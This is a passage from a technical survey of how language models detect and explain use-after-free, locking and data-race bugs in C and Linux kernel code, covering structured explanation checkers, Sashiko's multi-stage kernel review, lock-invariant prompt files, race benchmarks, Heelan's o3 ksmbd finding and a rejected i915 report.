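}
```

The comment beside `cache_remove` is out of date. That function now removes the key from an index and frees nothing. The real flaw is that when the reference count `refs` reaches zero, the code frees the entry and then reads its name for the log. Writing the log before the `if` would fix this.

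The model correctly reported a use-after-free, but its explanation was wrong. Based on the comment, it treated the entry as already freed by `cache_remove` and identified the line that lowers `refs` as the cause. A developer who followed this explanation might move the `cache_remove` call to the end of the function, but the log line would still read freed memory. When the team had a second model check the explanation, the comment misled that model too.

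The team's alternative, VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), requires the model to fill in a structured record that treats each piece of memory as NULL, allocated or freed. A use-after-free is then any access to freed memory, and a leak is the loss of the last pointer to allocated memory.

The record has four parts. The first lists the relevant pointers, their starting states and every operation on them. The second traces each state change along each path through the function. In the third, the model states whether the trace contains each type of flaw, and the fourth gives the verdict. The model's trace for the cache example compares with the true one as follows.

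| Step | State of `e` in the model's record | Actual state of `e` |
|---|---|---|
| `cache_lookup` | allocated | allocated |
| `cache_remove` | freed | allocated |
| `--e->refs` | freed, so the model reports a flaw here | allocated |
| `free(e)`, if the count is zero | missing | freed |
| `audit_log` reads `e->name` | missing | freed, so the flaw is here |

In this form, an ordinary program can find the errors. It searches the source for memory operations and finds two calls to `free` that the model left out. It also finds no support for the claim that `cache_remove` frees the entry.

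### Eight kinds of failure

VERA checks for eight kinds of failure. Simple programs do most of the checking, and a language model handles the parts that depend on meaning. To test this, the team planted known errors in records written by Sonnet 5. The last column shows how many VERA caught, as a range across five types of flaw and, where a language model did the checking, across three models.

| Failure | Example | Main checker | Planted errors caught |
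|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | the record omits a pointer or a call to `free` | program | 53–68% |
| External assumption | the model infers from a comment that a function frees memory | language model | 20–100% |
| Wrong change of state | the steps are in the wrong order | program | 100% |
| Alias error | two pointers share memory, but only one counts as freed | language model | 17–100% |
| Incomplete trace | the trace skips a call to `free` | program | 59–71% |
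| Invented path | the model has a branch run under the wrong condition | program | 100% |
| Reliance on dead code | the evidence is in a block that never runs | program | 44–91% |
| Contradictory verdict | the trace contains a violation, but the verdict is "safe" | program | 100% |

For incomplete traces, the text of the paper gives a figure of 91.5%, which does not match the 59% to 71% in its table.

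The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the planted errors closely match what the programs test for. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the check for invented paths confirms that every path in the trace also appears in the record's own list of paths. It does not compare the conditions with the source code, so a model that reversed the meaning of a NULL check could pass.

Programs were clearly more consistent than language models. When language models did all the checking, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 missed many planted errors, while Mistral Large caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms in up to 26% of cases on some checks. In a separate exercise, the three models listed whatever errors they could find in the same 3,000 records, and DeepSeek-V3 listed about twice as many as either of the others.

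### Errors behind right and wrong verdicts

For the main evaluation, the team collected 851 pairs covering use-after-frees, NULL pointers, leaks, double frees and unreleased resources. Six models, including Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 but neither of the GPT models, wrote records for them. Errors in the records were about as common when the verdict was right as when it was wrong.

| Failure | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
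|---|---|---|
| Scope error | 51% | 48% |
| Invented path | 23% | 22% |
| Incomplete trace | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Contradictory verdict | 64% | 59% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons, but many of the errors they count may have little to do with the verdict. A record fails the scope check if it leaves out any relevant pointer or memory operation, even one unrelated to the flaw, whereas a human expert can explain a use-after-free correctly without listing every pointer in the function. The paper's comparison of VERA with other checkers implies that VERA found an error in more than 90% of records. A checker that flags so many records can do little to separate sound explanations from unsound ones.

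Contradictions are harder to dismiss. In its record for `disk_seqf_stop`, Sonnet 5 recorded a pointer as NULL and used it in the next step, yet wrote that the code followed the rule against using NULL pointers. A language model that judged the explanation as a whole found nothing wrong. Such judges missed 87% of the errors VERA found, though that figure assumes VERA's findings are correct. Contradictions were more common in functions with many NULL checks, which fits the earlier finding that models often misdescribe these checks.

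The results on pairs suggest that models rely on how code looks. Models contradicted themselves on both versions of a function in at least half of the pairs, compared with the roughly 38% expected if errors on the two versions were unrelated. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, while only 37 real flaws were missed by all six. For unreleased resources, they flagged 75% of the flawed functions and 73% of the safe ones. The code that releases a resource may be outside the function, and models tended to report a leak when that code was not shown.

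### Does access to the rest of the code help?

The hand audit covered one type of flaw, and the models saw functions in isolation, without tools. SVEN is also public, so the models may have trained on it. For the main evaluation, the team added flaws published after the models' training and found no significant difference in error rates, which suggests that memorization does not explain the results.

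The lack of tools is a more serious limit, because many reviewers now use agents. In an exploratory test by Lu and colleagues, two coding agents that could look up code elsewhere in the project, Claude Code and Codex, scored 78 and 81 respectively on an F1 measure that requires the right cause as well as the right verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 with a simple prompt and no tools.

Sun and Meng's *DREA* (2026) found that access to the whole project improved models' verdicts more than their explanations. It tested models on 100 published flaws in Python projects, first showing them only the function and then adding a second model that searched the project on request. GPT-4.1 judged whether each explanation matched the documented flaw, and agreed with two human experts on at least 94% of a sample of 50.

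| Model | Flaws detected, function only | Of these, explained correctly | Flaws detected, whole project | Of these, explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 23 | 80 | 36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54 | 29 | 59 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 31 | 53 | 36 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 41 more flaws with access to the project than without it, but explained only 13 more correctly. An explanation counted as wrong if it described a different flaw, even a real one. Many of the wrong explanations gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the actual flaw was. DeepSeek-V3.2 processed 37% more text on the flaws it missed than on those it detected, so its misses did not come from searching too little. Running the program can confirm that a flaw exists, but even a crash does not prove that the model has correctly identified the flaw's cause.

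## Why do models misjudge what a lock protects?

The wrong explanations so far mostly concern memory. Locks are harder to review because the code that takes a lock and the code it protects are often in different functions. In the invented example below, a reviewer can report a bug that isn't there or miss a real one in the same few lines.

### One helper, two verdicts

A program keeps a pool of items on a linked list. The items sit in a fixed array, so taking one off the list frees no memory. `remove_item` calls the helper `unlink_item` to do the removal.

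```c
static void unlink_item(struct pool *p, struct item *it)
{
    list_del(&it->node);
    p->count--;
}

void remove_item(struct pool *p, int id)
{
    struct item *it;

    mutex_lock(&p->lock);
    it = find_item(p, id);
    if (it)
        unlink_item(p, it);
    mutex_unlock(&p->lock);
}
```

The helper changes a shared list and a shared counter without taking a lock. Its callers must hold `p->lock`, but nothing in the helper shows this, so a model that sees only the helper may well falsely report a race. `remove_item` takes the pool's mutex before it searches the list, and so does the only other caller, `empty_pool`.

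Acting on the false alarm would introduce a deadlock. If a developer added `mutex_lock(&p->lock)` to the helper, `remove_item` would take the mutex and then call a function that tries to take it again. A thread cannot take a kernel mutex it already holds, so the thread would wait forever.

Some months later, another developer adds a function that removes items past their expiry date.

```c
void expire_item(struct pool *p, int id)
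{
    struct item *it = find_item(p, id);

    if (it && it->expired)
        unlink_item(p, it);
}
```

The code now has a real flaw. Suppose the list holds A, B, C and D, and one thread removes B through `remove_item` while another removes C through `expire_item`. The table shows only the forward pointers.

| Thread 1 removes B, holding the lock | Thread 2 removes C, without the lock | List from the start |
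|---|---|---|
| reads that B sits between A and C | | A, B, C, D |
| | reads that C sits between B and D | A, B, C, D |
| makes A point to C | | A, C, D |
| | makes B point to D | A, C, D |

Both removals have finished, but C is still on the list. If the program then puts C on a different list, a search of this one will continue into the other. Thread 1 held the lock throughout, but a lock blocks only the threads that try to take it. The Linux kernel documentation guarantees only that a processor holding a lock sees the changes made before an earlier holder released "that same lock".

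Adding `expire_item` did not change the text of `unlink_item`, so a reviewer who reads only `unlink_item` has no basis for giving a different verdict before and after the addition, and one of the two verdicts must be wrong. `expire_item` does not look dangerous on its own, because it never touches the list directly. To find the flaw, a model has to check at every call to `unlink_item` whether the thread already holds the lock.

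Ian Rogers, who helped launch Sashiko, an open-source system that uses language models to review proposed Linux kernel changes, gave this as a typical question the model must answer. He added that most such tools end up relying heavily on `grep`, which searches files for text. A search for `unlink_item` would find `expire_item`, but the model would still have to check whether the callers of `expire_item` take the lock, and so on up the call chain.

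### Which lock, and for how long?

Suppose a model spots the missing lock and proposes to take it just before `unlink_item` and release it just after. Two threads could still both find the same item before either takes the lock, then remove it one after the other. The second removal would damage the list and lower the count again. The lock has to cover the search as well, just as a bank must hold its lock from the balance check through the subtraction.

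It also has to be the right lock. If a program has two pools, `a` and `b`, each has its own mutex, and both are called `lock`. This code takes a lock and still leaves the list unprotected:

```c
mutex_lock(&a->lock);
unlink_item(b, it);
mutex_unlock(&a->lock);
```

The mismatch is easy to see here, but in real code the function may use two pointers with similar names. Sometimes both lead to the same pool and the code is correct, so a reviewer has to trace where each pointer came from.

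This problem affected static analyzers long before it affected language models. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) lists deriving the locking rules as one of three main challenges in finding races in systems code. One way to derive a rule is to look at what most of the code does. If 19 of the 20 places that change a list hold a certain lock, the twentieth is worth checking. In the pool example, only two of the three callers hold the lock, which is weak evidence for any rule. Static tools also usually cannot tell which parts of a program may run at the same time, so they raise many false alarms.

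### Sleeping, lock order and RCU

The right fix for `expire_item` also depends on what calls it. If a timer does, the pool needs a spinlock instead of a mutex, as the cache in Russell's guide does, and every function that uses the pool must switch to the spinlock. A thread must not sleep while holding a spinlock, so the reviewer has to check whether anything between the lock and the unlock could sleep, including memory allocations.

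The type of spinlock call also matters, because if the timer interrupts the thread that holds the lock and then waits for that lock, neither can continue. Russell's guide in the Linux kernel documentation recommends `spin_lock_bh()`, which prevents such interruptions on the same processor. According to the same documentation, the common spinlock type becomes a sleeping lock on kernels built for real-time use, so a reviewer may also need to know how the kernel was configured.

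Locks can fail even when every function takes the right ones. Suppose `move_item(from, to)` locks the first pool, then the second, and moves an item between them. One thread moves an item from `a` to `b` while another moves one from `b` to `a`. If each takes its first lock before the other takes its second, both wait forever. Programmers prevent this deadlock with a rule about lock order, for instance that every thread locks the pool with the lower memory address first. The function looks correct to a reviewer who imagines only one thread running it, and the rule may be in another file or not written down at all.

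If the developers convert the pool to RCU, a search marked as an RCU read no longer needs the mutex, so a warning about the missing mutex would be a false alarm. But removals still need the mutex. Wrapping the body of `expire_item` in `rcu_read_lock()` and `rcu_read_unlock()` would make it look protected but would not fix the flaw from the table.

A model may know all these general rules and still misjudge whether `expire_item` is correct, because the answer depends on facts about this pool, such as which threads reach it and whether its readers use RCU.

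### What the people who run reviews report

Few studies measure locking errors separately, so the evidence is mostly practitioners' experience. The studies that counted models' reasoning errors by type looked at checks, arithmetic and the state of memory.

Roman Gushchin (2026), the Google engineer who leads Sashiko, wrote in May 2026 that complex locking issues are "really hard" for the best current models. He made the comment in a kernel mailing-list thread called *Stop false review statements*. Another developer, Mauro Carvalho Chehab, suspected that any decent model running on a developer's own graphics card would report most of the major problems in a set of patches. Gushchin disagreed, writing that models differ in which bugs they spot and how many false positives they produce.

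He also described how one problem distracts a model from another. In his experience, a model that has noticed a memory leak "can't think anymore" about locking issues. A model that misses a locking flaw this way may still know the locking rule, and might have found the flaw if the leak had not been there.

Gushchin gave no figures for locking, and the remark supported his argument that small local models could not replace the large one behind his service. But it was also an admission about his own system, which then ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He has seen the output of a very large number of reviews, and the difficulty he describes is what we would expect from the pool example. Models can still find such flaws. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 found a use-after-free between threads in ksmbd, the kernel's built-in file server.

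### Reading the same patch several times

Sashiko counters distraction by having the model read each patch several times, looking for a different kind of problem each time. The documentation in the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* lists eleven stages. The first three cover the purpose of the change, whether the code matches its description, and the flow of execution. Stage 4 looks for memory leaks, use-after-frees and other object-lifetime errors, and stage 5 covers locks, deadlocks and RCU. Because locks have their own stage, the model still checks them even if it spent all of stage 4 on a leak. Two more stages cover security and hardware, and the last four merge the findings, test them and write the report.

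The testing stages matter for locks because the model may reach different conclusions in different passes. In the original pool example, it might report in one pass that `unlink_item` takes no lock, and in another look up `remove_item` and dismiss the concern. Stage 9 compares the raised and dismissed concerns and keeps only those that survive a check against the code. This should remove the false alarm about `unlink_item` but keep the warning once `expire_item` exists, if the model finds that new caller.

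In a message of March 2026, Gushchin reported that the multi-stage method raised the share of bugs found by almost 10% over his first attempt, which used an existing set of prompts nearly unchanged. The project also estimates that Sashiko finds about half of the known bugs in its test set. Both figures cover bugs of every kind, so neither measures how well Sashiko finds locking bugs.

Some of the gain may come from repetition alone. Gushchin also noted that running the same review several times and combining the results improves quality. Suppose one general pass has a 30% chance of noticing a certain locking flaw. If three passes were independent, the chance that at least one would notice it is

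1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

A model that misses a flaw once tends to miss it again, so repeated passes by the same model would gain less than independent passes would. Testing whether a special locking pass does better than plain repetition would require comparing it with an equal number of general passes on the same locking flaws. False alarms also add up across passes, which is one reason for the stages that test the findings.

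Gushchin estimated that an average review of a single patch with Gemini 3.1 Pro used 3.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). The model used much of that total to follow code through many files.

In *AI review prompt updates* (2026), Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta, announced a version of his review prompts that splits a large patch into chunks and gives each chunk to the model as a separate task. A script first collects the changed functions, the types and the record of which functions call which, so that the model doesn't have to find them. Mason reported that this catches more bugs and often uses fewer tokens, but he gave no numbers. NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, a guide for developers of the kernel's networking code, recommends this mode for large patches and the older single prompt for small and medium ones.

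Splitting code into chunks can make locking harder to check, a drawback Sashiko's passes do not have. If `unlink_item` and `expire_item` fall into different chunks, no task starts with both functions. The model can then see them together only if it uses the list of callers.

### Writing the rules down

Mason's prompts also deal with the other half of the problem, the unwritten rules. They are a public collection of text files that a model reads before or during a review. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026), Gushchin's announcement of Sashiko, names them as the system's basis. One file "teaches the AI how to review locks and detect misuse", according to the kernel developer Harry Yoo, whom Kim (2026) quotes in a thread on the deadlock detector DEPT. Other files each cover one subsystem (a part of the kernel with its own maintainers), such as the scheduler, which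 decides which thread runs next. They set out the subsystem's invariants, the conditions that its code relies on always being true.

A locking rule is an invariant of this kind. For the pool, an entry might read:

```text
p->lock protects p->items and p->count.
unlink_item() does not take the lock. Callers must hold p->lock
from before the search until after the removal.
Timers never call these functions.
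```

With this entry, a model has no reason to report the helper, and it has a rule that `expire_item` breaks. If the entry said "callers hold the lock" instead of "callers must hold the lock", a model might take that as fact and approve the new function without checking. Claude Sonnet 5 made a similar mistake with `disk_seqf_stop` when it trusted a supposed kernel convention that did not cover that case.

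Kernel developers have found the prompts useful for more than AI review. In December 2025, Theodore Ts'o pointed out that they record invariants missing from the kernel's documentation. Although Mason wrote them for Anthropic's Claude, Ts'o said that he and others had used them successfully with Gemini 2.5 and 3, which suggests that the benefit comes at least partly from the facts in the prompts rather than from instructions tuned to one model. Ts'o was answering Julia Lawall, who wanted a way to write down the invariants "in the head of the developer" so that a machine could check them. The Linux kernel documentation describes a compiler feature that does this for some locking rules. Mason (2025) agreed that the details belonged in the kernel's documentation, and said that he had removed most of the instructions on how to conduct a review to focus on how the kernel works.

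Christopherson (2026), who works on the kernel's virtualization code, supported the same move because keeping the facts beside the code would let the experts who already review changes to that code correct both at once. He also wanted the documentation for human readers, and did not mind if it took AI review to get people to write it. Gushchin suggested keeping the entries short. He thought a small list of things that are hard to grasp from the code could help models find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms, while long documentation might do harm.

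### When the written rule is wrong

Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory management, warned that invariants with subtle errors are worse than no documentation. A model given a wrong rule is likely to make the same mistake in every review, and with more apparent authority, whereas a model with no written rule may guess differently each time. In the pool example, the last line of the entry becomes false as soon as somebody sets a timer that calls `expire_item`. A model that trusts the entry would then recommend a mutex where the code must not sleep.

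Mason agreed in January 2026 and said he wanted each subsystem to own its prompts. The maintainers of the scheduler and the Network File System (NFS) had already contributed theirs. But in April Mason told Stoakes that the subsystem guides were mostly AI-generated, and agreed that such text needs very close review. If a model misjudges what a lock protects while writing a guide, any later review that uses the guide can repeat the error.

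Fuad Tabba, a Google engineer, wrote the guides for Arm processors and for the kernel's virtualization system, KVM. In *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), the abstract of a talk for an October 2026 conference, he reported that his guides catch real bugs but had also failed in two ways. One claim was wrong from the start, and another became wrong when the code changed. Earlier that year, kernel developers had discussed moving the prompts into the kernel's source code. The idea had support, but they had not settled who would be responsible for the contents. Tabba proposed that each guide have a named owner and that every claim cite the code or a specification. Every rule would also come with a real patch whose correct verdict is known, so that anyone could test whether a model applies the rule properly.

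Two patches could test whether a model has understood the rule for the pool. One adds `expire_item` without the lock, and the other adds it with the lock held from the search to the removal. The model should report the first and accept the second, as in the paired tests of bounds checks. A model that passes could still misjudge the next patch. Tabba acknowledged that there is no mechanical check that a model with correct context reaches the right conclusion.

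Gushchin expected a better model to guess less where the written context is thin. This is a prediction about guessing in general, not a measurement of how newer models handle locks. His remark dates from May 2026, and models have improved quickly since, so locking may already be easier for the newest models than for those he had in mind.

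## Can models tell when threads interfere with each other?

Besides knowing which lock protects a piece of data, a reviewer looking for a race has to notice that two threads can access the data at the same time and work out which order of their steps causes the error. Researchers have tested models on this mostly with short programs in which every race is already known.

### Short programs with known races

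*Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used DataRaceBench, a public collection of small C and C++ programs for testing race detectors. The programs use OpenMP, in which the programmer marks code for the compiler to divide among threads. In one program, threads split up the iterations of a loop that runs `a[i] = a[i+1] + 1`. Iteration 499 reads `a[500]` and iteration 500 overwrites it, so if different threads run those two iterations, the result depends on which goes first.

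Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataRaceBench V1.4.1 and DataRaceBench-ML V0.1*, describe a subtler program in the same collection. In simplified form, its two threads do this:

```c
/* thread 1 */
x = 1;
#pragma omp critical(A)
s = 1;

/* thread 2 */
while (!done) {
    #pragma omp critical(B)
    if (s) done = 1;
}
x = 2;
```

Thread 2 waits for the flag `s` before it writes to `x`. OpenMP lets only one thread at a time into critical sections that share a name. If both sections were called A, the second write to `x` would always follow the first. With different names, the sections act like separate locks, so nothing orders the writes.

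Chen and colleagues used 198 of the programs, 100 with a data race and 98 without. They removed the comments, which state the answer, and asked four models whether each program contained a data race. They also ran Intel Inspector, a tool that monitors memory accesses while a program runs, and got results for 196 programs.

| Reviewer | Races found | False alarms | F1 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
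| Intel Inspector | 88 of 99 | 44 of 97 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 77 of 100 | 28 of 98 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66 of 100 | 55 of 98 | 60 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 65 of 100 | 57 of 98 | 59 |
| StarChat | 63 of 100 | 68 of 98 | 55 |

GPT-4 missed more races than Inspector but raised fewer false alarms, and its balanced accuracy was slightly higher (74% against 72%). The other three models did about as well as guessing. A reviewer who answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 67, higher than any of theirs.

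GPT-4 did much worse when the team asked it to identify the pair of memory accesses that caused the race. It identified the right pair in only 14 of the 100 racy programs, and its F1 fell to 19. Asking for details also reduced the number of races GPT-3.5 found, from 66 when the prompt asked only for a yes or no to 35 when the same prompt asked for both. Fine-tuning raised StarChat's F1 for yes-or-no verdicts from 55 to 60 but did not improve its ability to name the accesses.

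### Results that no interleaving can produce

Working through every interleaving still leaves out some of what real processors do. Suppose `x` and `y` both start at 0 and two threads run these steps:

| Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|
| `x = 1;` | `y = 1;` |
| `r1 = y;` | `r2 = x;` |

On an ordinary PC, `r1` and `r2` can both be 0, because each processor may briefly hold its write in a buffer while it goes on to the read. None of the six interleavings gives this result, because each starts with a write, and the other thread later reads that variable and sees 1.

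Programmers call memory "sequentially consistent" if it behaves as though the steps happened one at a time in some interleaving. A weaker set of rules, total store order (TSO), allows the delay just described. Partial store order (PSO) also lets one thread's writes to different places take effect out of order. For example, under PSO a thread might fill in a record and then set a flag called `ready`, and another thread could see the flag set but still read the old record. Correct use of a lock prevents both problems for the data it protects, so they matter mainly in code that shares data without locks, which includes a good deal of the kernel.

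*Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs* (Jain and Purandare, 2025) tested five models released between 2022 and 2024 under all three sets of rules. The tests used thread programs from SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools, and 25 litmus tests, which are tiny programs like the one above. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 were good at identifying data races and deadlocks when memory was sequentially consistent. Under TSO and PSO, all five models struggled to verify even small programs. They may have struggled because they had to set aside the order in which the statements appear in the code.

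### Newer models have to name the line

The most recent controlled test is *DRPBench*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It has 1,003 programs, also from SV-COMP, in which people marked 549 data races by variable and line. The test covered fifteen models, including reasoning models and agents. Gemini 3 with reasoning enabled had the highest F1, at 75. Most models scored below 60, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 9.

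Gemini 3's 75 is more comparable to the 19 GPT-4 got when it had to name the accesses than to the similar score GPT-4 got in 2023 by answering yes or no. The programs and scoring rules differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but models have clearly improved a great deal at locating races. Even the best still made many mistakes on programs far simpler than the kernel. *DRPBench* measures data races, not reordered memory, so it doesn't show whether newer models still have the trouble with reordering that Jain and Purandare found.

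*DRPBench* identifies two main ways in which models fail. One is distraction by a shared variable that appears in many places. A program may set a counter to zero before any thread starts, update it under a lock in three functions and read it without the lock in a fourth. The reviewer has to pick out the one access that matters. The other is failure to recognize unusual ways of keeping threads apart, such as this invented one:

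```c
while (atomic_exchange(&busy, 1))
    ;
total += n;
atomic_store(&busy, 0);
```

`atomic_exchange` writes 1 to `busy` and returns the old value in one indivisible step. Only one thread at a time can get 0 back and leave the loop, so `busy` works as a lock even though nothing in the code is called one. A model that looks for familiar lock calls would wrongly report a race on `total`. Kernel code has many locks like this, including single bits, and a model that does badly on them in test programs is likely to raise false alarms in kernel code too.

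In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write Java programs for 115 concurrency problems, then ran a model checker that explores the possible interleavings within set limits. The checker found deadlocks and races in these programs. But writing concurrent code is a different skill from spotting bugs in someone else's, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

### Looking for a known flaw in the kernel's file server

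In May 2025, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, which describes how he tested OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, on code from ksmbd. This is the Linux kernel's file server for SMB, the protocol behind shared folders in Windows. Heelan had already found a use-after-free in ksmbd by hand, CVE-2025-37778, and wanted to know whether o3 could find it too.

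The known flaw is in the code that logs a user in with Kerberos, a common authentication system. If the session is already valid, the code frees the record of the session's user. This is safe only if a later function replaces the record or nothing uses the old one, and neither is certain. To see this, a reviewer has to follow the later function and find the other code that reads the record.

Heelan chose the code for o3 to read by a rule that a program could apply to any command. He gave the model no tools and did not let it search. The code included the function that handles the login command, everything it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and closes connections, about 3,300 lines in total. His prompt explained what ksmbd does, asked for use-after-free flaws and urged the model to report no flaws rather than false ones. He ran the same prompt 100 times.

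| Model | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|
| o3 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 100 |

For o3, Heelan also lists 66 runs that found no bug and 28 false positives. With the 8 hits, these add up to 102, not 100, perhaps because he counted reports for one figure and runs for another. Either way, roughly three quarters of o3's reports were false.

Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7. With so few hits, a gap of 8 to 3 could easily be luck (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2), though a gap of 8 to 0 is unlikely to be luck (p is about 0.007). The known flaw is also a poor test of whether a model can reason about threads. The freed record can cause trouble even if requests arrive one after another, so a model could find the flaw without reasoning about two threads.

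### Two connections to one session

A second experiment gave better evidence about threads. To see whether he could skip the careful selection, Heelan gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, and again ran it 100 times. The model found the known flaw only once, but another report described a flaw he did not know about, now CVE-2025-37899.

This flaw is in the command that logs a user off, which contains code like this:

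```c
if (sess->user) {
    free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

SMB allows two connections to share one session. The logoff command waits only for requests on its own connection to finish before it frees anything, so a request on the other connection may still be running. That request has raised the session's reference count, which keeps the session in memory, but the record that `sess->user` points to has no reference count.

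| Thread A: a request on connection 2 | Thread B: a logoff on connection 1 | User record |
|---|---|---|
| raises the count on the session | | allocated |
| | waits for other requests on connection 1 | allocated |
| | frees the record | freed |
| reads `sess->user` and follows the pointer | | freed, so the flaw is here |
| | sets `sess->user` to NULL | freed |

o3's report explained all of this correctly, including the wait that covers only one connection and the count that protects only the session. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly described a language model finding a flaw of this kind before.

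A reader of Heelan's post objected that a model could have found the new flaw by matching patterns, since it resembled the old one and both involved freeing the same record. The flaws are similar, and Heelan had asked for use-after-free flaws. But o3 needed more than the sight of a `free` call to give the explanation it did. It had to connect how SMB shares sessions, the limited wait and the missing count, which are in different parts of 12,000 lines of code. Heelan replied that he made no claim about whether models really reason, and only cared whether he could build useful tools with them.

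The models also produced many wrong reports. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, and he recognized the new flaw because he knew the code well. All three models are now well over a year old, and none could look anything up, so his rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The benefit to a reviewer of running a model many times is also separate from the model's accuracy in a single reading.

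### Why clearing the pointer was not enough

When Heelan reported the Kerberos flaw, he proposed a one-line fix that set `sess->user` to NULL right after the `free`. Programmers often do this so that later code can check the pointer to see whether the record is gone. He realized the fix was insufficient when he read o3's report, because the logoff code already set the pointer to NULL and was still unsafe.

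The table shows one reason. Thread A can read the pointer in the short gap between thread B freeing the record and clearing the pointer. Thread A may also have copied the pointer earlier, and clearing the original doesn't change the copy. If A reads the pointer after B has cleared it, A gets NULL, and code that uses it without checking will crash the kernel.

Adding a NULL check to thread A would not help much. A could find the pointer valid, B could then free the record, and A would still use it. This is the same mistake as in the bank account example. A sound fix must keep the record in memory until every thread has finished with it, for example by giving the record its own reference count.

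Heelan had reached an earlier ksmbd flaw by using the fact that two connections can share a session, but he didn't think of this when he proposed a repair for the Kerberos flaw. When he reread o3's reports on that flaw, he found the same insufficient repair in some and a warning in others that a second connection would defeat it. He thought he might have done a better job with o3 than without it if he'd had the patience to read every report closely.

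Other kernel developers get repairs wrong too. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how kernel bugs are found and fixed, covers 6,946 fixed bugs from syzbot. Syzbot is Google's system for fuzzing the kernel, which means sending it endless generated requests to try to make it crash. At least 4.1% of the fixes repaired another fix in the same collection.

The survey also tested language models on 80 of these crashes, all hard cases in which developers had to revise their first fix. An agent based on Claude Fable 5 fully repaired 3, one based on Codex 5.6 repaired 4, and the best of the 13 setups repaired 5. A model told exactly which functions to change repaired only 2. The test covered all kinds of bugs, and the researchers could not let the models compile and run their patches at that scale, which probably held some of them back. Still, most of the failures came after a model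 had found at least one of the right files, so fixing a bug seems to take quite different abilities from finding roughly where it is.

### One kernel bug in five

Bai and colleagues found that concurrency played a part in 19.3% of the fixed bugs, more than any of the other five difficulties they tracked. About 10.9% of all fixes changed a lock or an instruction that controls memory order. One of these fixes repaired a deadlock in io_uring, a system for fast input and output, where two code paths took the same two locks in opposite orders. The percentages are approximate because the researchers sorted the bugs partly by words in the reports and patches. The true share of concurrency bugs may be higher, since fuzzing tends to miss races that need very rare timing.

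Concurrency bugs are also harder to demonstrate. Developers rely on a reproducer, a small program that triggers a bug again, to confirm the bug and test the repair.

| Fixed bugs from syzbot | Share with no reproducer |
|---|---|
| Concurrency bugs | 44.7% |
| All other bugs | 22.4% |

Data races almost never come with an input that reliably triggers them, because repeating the same requests does not repeat the same interleaving of threads. This makes a false report of a race hard to dismiss. A developer can often test a model's report of a missing bounds check by sending a number that is too large. But if a model reports a race and nothing crashes during testing, the race may not exist, or the tests may not have produced the interleaving that triggers it.

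### A race that the current code rules out

In March 2026 a contributor sent a patch for a use-after-free to the maintainers of i915, the Linux driver for Intel graphics chips. According to the bug report, one thread could close an object while another was still using it to prepare work for the chip. The maintainers asked for a log of the crash on the current code and a second run to show that the patch prevented it.

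The contributor claimed to have both, but the log came from a virtual machine that had never loaded the i915 driver and had not finished starting up. In *AI slop security report against i915*, Joonas Lahtinen (2026) rejected the report on behalf of the driver's maintainers. He concluded that a language model had written the contributor's emails, and pointed out that a driver's code cannot run if the driver is not loaded. He also said that the contributor might have found a real flaw by accident, and that somebody should look into it separately.

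That rejection concerned only the evidence. The contributor kept sending new versions of the patch, and on April 10 Lahtinen gave the technical reason for rejecting it. The patch raised the object's reference count in the function that used the object, but an earlier function, `eb_lookup_vma`, already took the reference when it looked the object up. Someone who read only the later function would see nothing keeping the object in memory while it was in use. The pool helper can mislead a reader in the same way, because it takes no lock and relies on its callers to hold one.

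The earlier function did have a weakness, though a different one from the one in the report. Its code looked roughly like this:

```c
rcu_read_lock();
vma = lookup(handle);
if (vma && vma->vm == vm)
    vma = tryget(vma);  /* raises the count */
rcu_read_unlock();
if (vma)
    return vma;
```

Here `vma` is a record of where an object sits in the graphics chip's memory, and `vm` is the address space in use. If the lookup finds a record from a different address space, the code skips `tryget` but returns the record anyway. The caller then holds a pointer from RCU-protected data after the read has ended, with no reference to keep it valid.

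Lahtinen's patch *Don't use VMA from wrong VM in EXECBUF* (2026) explains when this could happen. From 2019, a program could switch a graphics context (the driver's record of one program's work) to a different address space while other threads were using it, which made the race possible. In 2021 the developers changed the design so that a context's address space stays fixed, which made the race impossible. On this account, the function contained a real mistake for years, but since 2021 a rule enforced elsewhere had prevented it from doing harm.

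Not everyone accepted that account as a defense of the code. The maintainers later removed the comparison of address spaces. In May, Lahtinen proposed undoing a related repair, arguing in *Revert "i915: don't use a vma that didn't match the context VM"* (2026) that the use-after-free had been impossible since 2021. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, agreed that the repair was now unnecessary but called that reason "complete nonsense". He thought the comparison had never made sense, and that the code was badly wrong if the comparison ever failed.

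In the i915 report, the contributor described a race that the current code rules out and supported the claim with a worthless log. But nearby code did need repair, so the report was not pure invention. A test would correctly score it as a false positive, even though the investigation that followed improved the driver.

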